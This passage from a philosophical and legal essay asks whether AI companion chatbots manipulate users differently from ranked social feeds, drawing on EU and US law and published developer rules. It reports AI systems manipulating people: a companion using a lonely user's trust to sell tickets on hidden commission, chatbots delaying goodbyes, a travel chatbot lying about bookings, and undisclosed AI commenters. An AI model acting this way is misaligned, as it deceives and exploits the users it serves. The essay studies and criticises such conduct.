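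These rules don't cover the companion, because they apply to platforms that make users' content available to the public, and Alice's conversation is private. The law treats the two cases differently because it regulates platforms as distributors of other people's material, not because one is more manipulative than the other.

Very large platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks from the design of their services. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram may be breaking the Digital Services Act. It was concerned about their endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications and personalised recommendations. The company can contest this view. If the Commission confirms it, personalised ranking could be unlawful as part of an addictive design, even without proof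 that it manipulates users.

### Consumer law and the planned Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law offers Alice more protection than the AI Act does. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that mislead or pressure people into purchases they would not otherwise make, even if the harm isn't significant. It also treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading, unless that purpose is clear from the context. The companion's suggestion of a concert probably breaks this rule, since it looks like a friend's advice but earns a commission. Sharely's advertisement is labelled, and the rule doesn't cover the photos that came before it.

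In November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The Act would ban deceptive or manipulative interfaces outright and include a list of forbidden designs, which the Commission could extend. According to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), these designs push or mislead consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make. Examples are false claims that a product is running out and messages that shame people for refusing what the business wants. The proposal still has to pass through the EU's legislative procedure.

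Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", like a purchase, and recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, as well as categories such as age and disability. Both points confirm existing interpretations of the directive. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye could therefore be influencing a protected decision even if she buys nothing, and her loneliness might count as a vulnerability. It is less clear whether a ban on manipulative interfaces would cover what a chatbot writes.

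The proposal would also let users switch off addictive features such as autoplay. The Belgian politician Kathleen Van Brempt objects in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that the apps' design undermines the choice that the switch relies on. Her group in the European Parliament wants such features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users.

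The dispute is about what counts as consent. If autoplay starts switched on, Alice appears to accept it even if she never looks for the off switch. If it starts switched off, she has to choose it. That choice is better evidence of what she wants, although a platform might pester her until she agrees, which the ban on dark patterns would have to prevent.

### Companion and feed laws in the United States

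New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law treats these features as a reason for safeguards, not as manipulation. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a person and have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts.

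California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar duties and extra protections for minors. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a part that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a companion more. Alice already knows that her companion is a machine, so its operator could comply with the main duties of both laws and still use her loneliness to sell tickets.

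A 2024 California law calls a feed "addictive" if it selects or ranks posts using information about the user, with some exceptions, and forbids platforms from showing such a feed to children without a parent's consent. The definition is easy to apply because a regulator only has to know which data the feed uses, not whether anyone becomes addicted. But it covers harmless personalised feeds and leaves out unpersonalised ones that keep children scrolling all night.

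### What developers tell their models

AI developers can regulate influence that the law does not, and some have published rules for their models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, say that a model must never steer users to pursue its own agenda. Under the Spec, steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. A section added in October 2025 also discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model.

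The Model Spec's rule against a model pursuing an agenda "of its own" arguably doesn't stop the companion from selling Alice the tickets. The Spec forbids a model to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, but the commission on her tickets goes to the companion's operator, and the model suggests the concert on the operator's instructions. Other rules, such as those on honesty, would have to cover the hidden commission.

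Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude tells it not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This condition is close to Noggle's idea that an emotion should fit its situation, and it allows a truthful warning that frightens a smoker. Operators may not instruct Claude to manipulate users against their interests.

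The constitution also states that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This differs from the popular test of whether an influence would still work after disclosure, which very powerful influences can pass. Under Anthropic's test, the companion's question about Alice's evenings would look suspicious even if she would have bought the tickets anyway, because the operator benefits from her not knowing why the conversation led to them.

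A rule that relies on a model to judge its own influence is weak, because a model can justify harmful replies as good for the user, as one did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Such a model might readily disclose its reasons. These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and only tests can show how far the models comply.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is meant to identify capabilities dangerous enough to need special precautions. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm on a large scale could reasonably be expected to result. Like Article 5 of the AI Act, the threshold depends heavily on harm, and selling Alice two tickets falls far below it. DeepMind's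 experiments also measured how often a model used manipulative tactics, which would matter to Alice even if their effect was small.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities in its own framework in April 2025, choosing instead to address it through its Model Spec and its rules for users. DeepMind's threshold concerns what a model could do to many people, while the Model Spec concerns how a model should treat each person.

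No large platform appears to have published a comparable rule against manipulation by its own ranking. X has a policy on "platform manipulation", but it forbids users to deceive others or distort the platform's workings, for example by running networks of fake accounts. Facebook demotes "engagement bait", meaning posts that urge people to like or share them, while its own ranking model predicts likes and shares. A ranking formula can't follow a written instruction not to exploit envy, so a company would have to change what the formula rewards, and could publish a rule about that.

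The texts use the four criteria in very different ways:

| Text | Concealment | Intent | Effect | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Typical but not required | Not required | Distorted decisions and likely significant harm | Can make influence lawful persuasion, according to the guidelines |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Not required | Not required | Impaired choice | No explicit role |
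| New York's companion law | Operator must disclose that the companion is a machine | No role | No role | No role |
| OpenAI's rule on agendas | One form of steering | An agenda of the model's own | Not required | No explicit role |
| Anthropic's constitution | A warning sign | No explicit requirement | Rational agency bypassed | No explicit role |
| DeepMind's threshold | Not required | Not required | Severe harm on a large scale | No explicit role |

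### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated. He defines manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, though he does not claim that this definition settles every case. A moral right can have unclear limits, but a general legal right could leave people unsure what it forbids, or cover much ordinary flirting and salesmanship.

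Sunstein therefore suggests that the law should begin by banning specific practices that are clearly manipulative and do serious damage, such as tricking people into paying fees they never noticed. An approximate definition is enough for this because it only has to cover clear cases. Lawmakers could ban the companion's hidden commission without deciding whether wearing cologne on a date is manipulative.

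The list of forbidden designs in the Digital Fairness Act follows much the same approach. Such a list works best for practices that people invent and companies copy from one another, such as pre-ticked boxes, and less well when a system learns new tactics by itself. For example, a ban on false confirmations would not have covered the travel chatbot that switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them. A list therefore needs to be backed by a general rule that defines manipulation.

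## Whether the two differ in kind

Sharely and the companion differ in kind only if they require different moral explanations or at least different remedies. The legal distinction between them does not meet this condition, but four features of chatbots might: they write their own material, speak to the user as an adviser or friend, can answer her objections, and talk with her alone.

### Writing instead of selecting

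The argument from authorship has four steps:

1. A feed can show Alice only what somebody has already made.
2. A language model can write whatever would influence her most.
3. So a chatbot can influence her in ways that a feed cannot.
4. This difference calls for another moral explanation or another remedy.

In Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), Klenk draws the distinction behind the first two steps. The third step shows only that chatbots may be more powerful than media platforms, which could still be a difference of degree.

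One objection to this is that a platform with enough posts may already hold one that suits Alice as well as anything a model could write. Sharely did not need a text about lonely evenings, because her friends' photos had the same effect.

A rough calculation shows how far this objection goes. Suppose that ten details about Alice matter, such as her age, her city, her taste in music and the nights she is free. Suppose also that each detail fits one post in ten, independently of the others. In a catalogue of N posts, the average number that fit k details is

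N × (1/10)ᵏ

On average, a catalogue of a billion posts would contain 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.1 posts that match all ten details, so the chance of finding even one is about 10%. To keep the same chance with each further detail, the catalogue would have to be ten times as large, while a chatbot would only have to add a phrase.

Near misses are much more common. On the same assumptions, about nine posts fit at least nine of the ten details, and about 370 fit at least eight. Real details also tend to go together, which makes good matches more common than the formula suggests. For example, people who like the same small band are often of similar age and live in the same few cities. But some details are far rarer than one in ten, such as advice to invite Brandon, which hardly any post contains.

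A feed also does not have to rely on a single post. Ranking software that picks ten posts from 500 candidates and puts them in order has about 9 × 10²⁶ sequences to choose from. Alice was made envious by a sequence of posts that none of her friends had composed. In this sense a feed is an author too, although it cannot add words of its own.

It is unclear how much an exact match matters. Personalisation added little in the largest experiments on political persuasion, and Klenk calls the effect of targeting contested and, if anything, small. But those experiments measured opinions on general questions. A suggestion to invite Brandon to a particular concert turns a vague wish into a plan only because it is specific. Exact matches may therefore matter more for getting someone to act than for changing their opinion.

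Authorship also affects who is responsible. When a feed shows a false health claim, the platform can say that someone else wrote it and that it only passed the claim on. A chatbot's operator can't point to another author. But the reader has the same complaint in both cases, because who wrote the claim doesn't change how it misleads her.

The fourth step therefore holds for remedies at most, since a chatbot has no unranked version to switch to.

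### Speaking as a friend

The companion speaks to Alice as though it were on her side. Greenspan gives a reason to think this matters morally. She argues that objectionable manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange, because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the other person's choices. What is fair depends partly on the relationship. A friend may cheer someone up by steering her attention to the good parts of her life, and a teacher may play down the problems of his subject to get beginners interested. We allow friends and teachers this influence, and they can abuse it. Greenspan compares such abuse to a mutiny in which Ulysses's crew exploits his having tied himself to the mast.

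Applied to Alice, the argument is as follows:

1. How manipulation wrongs someone depends partly on the trust she has placed in the manipulator.
2. Alice trusts the companion as a friend, and she does not trust Sharely's ranking in that way.
3. So manipulation by the companion betrays a trust that manipulation by Sharely does not.
4. So the two cases need different moral explanations.

A company that offers Alice a chatbot as a friend has invited her to trust the company, and it can betray that trust even if a chatbot can neither be a friend nor betray one. A con man who courts a widow for her savings also betrays her trust, even though he never loved her. This argument applies only where a company has made such an offer. If Alice confided in a bot that looks up train times, its maker would not betray a friendship by showing her an advertisement.

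Another objection is that Alice trusts her feed too, perhaps more deeply because she never thinks about it. *Invisible Influence* (Susser 2019) describes how people who are used to a technology stop noticing it and attend to what they are using it for, as a carpenter attends to the nail and not the hammer. Alice likewise pays attention to her friends and not to Sharely. She relies on it to show her what their lives are like, so it misleads her if it shows only their parties.

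She relies on the two for different things, though. She expects Sharely to show her a roughly representative picture, but she doesn't expect it to wish her well. When she finds out about the ranking, she can complain that the picture was distorted, whereas her complaint about the commission would be that something she took for a friend was working for somebody else.

A defender of continuity could accept all this and correctly point out that Greenspan's complaint of unfairness is general enough to cover both cases. Burglary and embezzlement are both theft, but only the explanation of embezzlement has to mention that the owner had entrusted the money to the thief. Likewise, a full explanation of what the companion's operator did to Alice has to mention the trust it invited, but an explanation of what Telos did does not.

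The argument from address is therefore sound, but its second premise is about a product that offers friendship. It does not cover chatbots that offer none, and it would also apply to a human pen friend who secretly sold tickets.

### Answering objections

A chatbot can answer a person's objection as soon as they raise it. Suppose each person has exactly one of five equally common objections to going to a concert, and a good answer convinces half of the people who have that objection. An advertisement with room for one answer convinces 1/5 × 1/2 = 10% of its readers, while a chatbot that hears each person's objection first convinces 50%. But a feed could show an advertisement answering a different objection each evening. After five evenings it would also have convinced 50%, provided that people kept reading, so the chatbot's only advantage in this example is speed.

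Feeds also respond to their users, but to what people do rather than what they say. What people say usually reveals more about why they hesitate, but the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how much conversation adds to persuasion.

This would be a difference in kind only if dialogue removed a defence that a feed leaves in place. The idea has some merit. People often protect themselves from a sales pitch by thinking of a reason to refuse. Greenspan describes manipulators who deceive nobody but put a person in a position where she has to give in to meet her own standards, save face, or hold her own in an argument. A chatbot could do this by replying to one reason after another until Alice had none left that she could put into words. She might still have a good reason to stay at home, such as a sense that she needs a quiet week, even if it sounds feeble as an argument.

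However, honest advisers also answer objections. A doctor who addresses a patient's worries one at a time treats him with more respect than one who hands him a leaflet. Both the best and the worst kinds of influence can involve dialogue, so dialogue alone can't explain what makes influence wrong. That depends on whether the answers are honest and whether the adviser accepts a refusal.

Alice can also ask the companion whether anyone earns money if she buys the tickets, and a law could require a truthful answer. She cannot ask Sharely, but a platform can offer a button that explains why an advertisement appears, which serves a similar purpose less flexibly. This is a small difference in the form of the remedy.

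### One voice and few witnesses

According to the argument from the single voice, people protect one another from manipulation by contradicting and exposing it, which they can do only when they see it. A feed has many speakers, and other people can read their posts. On Sharely, for example, somebody might comment under a party photo that the evening was dull, and another friend might post a picture from her sofa. A private conversation with the companion has only one speaker apart from the user and usually no witnesses, so nobody interrupts. Manipulation by a chatbot is therefore more likely to go unchallenged.

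Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), note that Emilia finally exposes Iago's plot in *Othello*, but that few people do the same online, where victims often don't know that anyone has manipulated them, let alone who. Their examples include YouTube videos, personalised search results and political campaigns on Facebook, as well as voice assistants, so their point counts against a sharp contrast between platforms and AI systems. All of Alice's friends can see the photos on Sharely, but they can't see the order in which she saw them, and none of them knows that she saw twelve parties in a row.

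Alice has better evidence against the companion than against Sharely, because the conversation leaves a transcript that she can show to Brandon, while yesterday's feed is gone unless she recorded it. The public's position is different, because a journalist can read a widely shared post and publish a reply to it but cannot reply to a slanted remark that a chatbot has made in ten million private conversations.

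The many accounts in a feed may also be less independent than they look. One piece of software selects which accounts a user sees, and one team can run several of them, as the undisclosed comments on Reddit showed.

Auditing, one remedy for manipulation, can intrude more on people who use chatbots than on people who use feeds. Researchers can study feeds by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, as several of the experiments on X did. To study chatbots, they can pose as users or ask people to donate transcripts. Those transcripts contain what people have confided, so checking them for manipulation intrudes on the user more than checking posts written for an audience. This practical difference does not show that manipulating people in private is a different kind of wrong.

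### The case for continuity

In a chapter of the same book, Jongepier and Klenk suggest treating features of new technology as "aggravating factors" when they sometimes or typically make manipulation more effective, more harmful, or harder to avoid or contest. They discuss personalisation, opacity, flow and a lack of user control, and mention human-likeness as a possible fifth factor.

Both of Alice's systems are personalised and opaque, and both give her limited control. The feed probably induces more flow, the state in which a person is too absorbed to reflect. Someone can know that a platform is trying to steer her and still lose sight of it while she scrolls. Jongepier and Klenk mention research on adding "friction", or deliberate interruptions, as a remedy, and this could work for a long chat as well as for a long scroll. The companion is more human-like. On this account, the two systems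 have the same factors to different degrees.

None of the factors makes a technology manipulative by itself. Jongepier and Klenk note that care robots for people with dementia may work better if they have human features and hide some of their workings. They are also sceptical of the larger claims for personalisation. Alexander Nix, who ran the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, boasted in 2016 of knowing which messages would appeal to which voters. But such boasts help attract clients, and propaganda has long influenced crowds with the same message for everybody.

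The theory of aggravating factors leaves open whether human-likeness only makes people easier to influence or also leads them to place a trust that a company can then betray. The argument from address depends on the answer. Easier influence is a difference of degree, but a betrayal of trust would be a separate wrong. A thief who dresses as a nurse to rob patients uses a more effective method and also abuses the trust that patients place in nurses. Jongepier and Klenk's definition allows for this second wrong, because a factor that makes manipulation harder to contest may also make it wrong in another way. One can therefore accept their framework and still think that some companions differ in kind from feeds.

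The political philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue for continuity on other grounds. They write about "automated influence", the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them to change their behaviour. This covers feeds, search engines and online advertising, and seems to cover any chatbot that uses personal data to steer its users. Critics usually look at what such a system does to one person. Benn and Lazar call this the interactional approach and think it misses the larger, structural problem.

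They find the individual wrongs mostly modest. A targeted advertisement seldom changes anyone's mind, and it matters little which of two products someone buys. They add that attempted manipulation shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to work than when it is sure to. Otherwise, everyone who saw an advertisement and ignored it would have nearly as serious a complaint as someone whom a skilled manipulator was certain to fool.

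An influence that fails with almost everybody can still change what a large group does. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation". For instance, if a message reaches ten million voters and has a 1 in 200 chance of changing each one's vote, it will change about 50,000 votes. They worry because a few companies hold this power and outsiders cannot measure it. Even an exaggerated belief that somebody controls other voters damages democracy, because people stop taking one another's arguments seriously.

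It would then matter little whether Sharely or the companion had treated Alice worse. One company could own both and use what it learned from her scrolling to improve the chat. Benn and Lazar doubt that individual consent can solve the problem, and want societies to decide collectively how companies may use behavioural data and the power it gives them. That remedy would be the same for feeds and chatbots, which is some reason to think the two don't differ in kind.

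But the structural complaint does not replace Alice's own. If Telos and the companion's operator were tiny firms with a few hundred users each, neither could swing an election, but the operator would still have used Alice's trust to sell her tickets.

Benn and Lazar's low estimate of individual wrongs also rests on evidence about online advertising. By their standards, manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leaves someone with a much worse option. The e-book experiment suggests that a chatbot can be much more effective than a conventional display. If that is also true in ordinary use, single acts of manipulation matter more than when feeds and advertisements were the main concern. The structural problem would also grow, because the same companies would have a stronger tool.

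### Feeds that generate and advisers that select

Unlike a feed, an AI companion writes its own material and speaks as a friend. We can tell which of these features matters by looking at systems that have only one of them.

Some feeds already consist of generated content. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025. The app copied TikTok's scrolling feed, and users could scan their faces and let other people put them in videos. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes Sora as an attempt to win the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract elsewhere. According to *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*, downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February.

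OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and an updated note on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the product became unavailable on 26 April. The company gave no public reason. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the closure would free up resources for new AI models. It also says that interest had dropped after OpenAI restricted videos of celebrities. Sora's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether generated feeds can hold people's attention.

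In 2025 Meta added Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, to its Meta AI app. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's model can work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot". In August 2026, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed a Meta app for AI video among the company's experiments. By then Meta had also released Pocket in the United States. Pocket's users describe a small game, a model builds it, and the result joins a feed where others can play, save and alter it, according to Engadget's *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available*.

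On Sora and Pocket, a person thinks of something, a model makes it, and a feed offers it to other people. This makes the catalogue easier to enlarge, but the feed still chooses from a catalogue. By the earlier calculation, ten times as many videos would let it match only one more detail about Alice.

A more radical product would make each video for one viewer, based on how she reacted to the last. If Sharely worked like this, it could show Alice strangers enjoying themselves in whatever kind of club she envied most, even if none of her friends went to parties. The feed would have no unranked version, because there would be no existing posts to put in order. The available remedies would therefore be like those for a chatbot, but the moral explanation would be like that for an ordinary feed, because the feed would not be posing as her friend.

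Advertising is also moving from selecting what people see to writing it. Benn and Lazar distinguish targeting, which means choosing who sees an advertisement for a product, from tailoring, which means advertising the same product differently to different people. They think most online advertising is targeting. Companies can also try several versions on each group and keep the one that sells best. Generative AI makes tailoring much cheaper, because a model can write a new version for each person.

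Suppose a ticket seller uses a model to tell Alice that a concert will be small and friendly, and to tell Brandon that it will be the wildest night of the year. Both would probably trust the advertisement less if they saw each other's version. Benn and Lazar object to tailoring, whether or not one calls it manipulation, on the grounds that it may work only because people don't know that others receive a different message. The remedy could be a public archive of all the versions, which would take more work than an archive of one advertisement but would be no different in principle.

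Greenspan discusses a charity appeal with the line "You can help this child, or you can turn the page", and asks what would happen if it could pick out "you in particular". A generated advertisement can do that by using Alice's name and mentioning that she has been at home a lot lately. The advertisement is addressed to her directly, but openly on behalf of a seller. Alice may find it intrusive or unfair, but she has no reason to feel let down by a friend.

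The opposite combination also exists. Susser describes an example from research on health apps. Garmin's fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual and showed her a graph of the decrease along with ten healthy habits for work, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The app didn't need a language model to do this. It selected ready-made content, as a feed does, but it did so in the role of a health adviser, and the user could reasonably complain that its advice was for sale. That complaint is closer to the one about the companion than to the one about Sharely.

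The betrayal therefore comes from the role a company gives its product. Chatbots make such a role much easier to fill convincingly, which is why the issue arises so often with them.

### Six cases compared

The table applies the four criteria to six typical products, assuming an operator who hopes to use the influence for profit or some other purpose. Individual products may do better or worse.

| Case | Concealment | Intent | Effect | Consent |
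|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Hides the reasons for the order, though most people know the commercial aim | Company seeks engagement, and software may find the tactic | None detected in some large experiments, a political shift in one | To the service, doubtfully to the ranking |
| Targeted advertisement | Shows the seller but hides much of the targeting | Seller means to sell | Usually small for each person, possibly large in total | To advertising in general |
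| Generated feed | As for a ranked feed, and may also hide that scenes are invented | As for a ranked feed | Unknown | To the service, doubtfully to content made to exploit a mood |
| General assistant | May hide instructions and payments | Depends on the operator's instructions | Can change opinions in one conversation when told to persuade | To advice, not to secret selling |
| Companion chatbot | May hide who profits from the attachment | Company may seek attachment, and training may find the tactic | Can delay goodbyes, with unknown effects over months | To company and perhaps attachment, not to every use of it |
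| Undisclosed AI commenter | Hides that the speaker is a machine | Operator means to persuade | Uncertain, since the best-known results are unreliable | To debate with people, not with invented ones |

The rows for the two feeds and the advertisement differ mostly in degree. A generated feed has no unranked version, so the available remedies differ, but this is the weaker sort of difference because the reasons are technical. The privacy problem in auditing chatbots is also a difference of this weaker sort. The speed with which a chatbot answers objections does not meet the working definition.

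Betrayed trust does make a difference in kind. When an AI companion uses a lonely person's trust to sell her something, the wrong needs a moral explanation that a ranked feed does not. The remedy also differs, because the operator owes her a duty like that of an adviser, who must put the client's interests first or disclose that he doesn't. The same applies to a general assistant that presents its advice as impartial but secretly takes payment for it. An assistant that has nothing to sell and answers honestly may not be manipulative at all.

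The undisclosed commenter also differs in kind from a ranked feed, because it deceives people about who is speaking. But paid human writers could deceive people in the same way, so AI has not created a new kind of manipulation here.

Neither of these differences matches the distinction between selecting content and writing it. Sharely could leave its ranking unchanged and add a cheerful guide called Sam, who introduces the photos with a few prewritten lines and says he picked them because he cares how Alice is doing. If she came to believe him, Telos would owe her much the same explanation as the companion's operator would.
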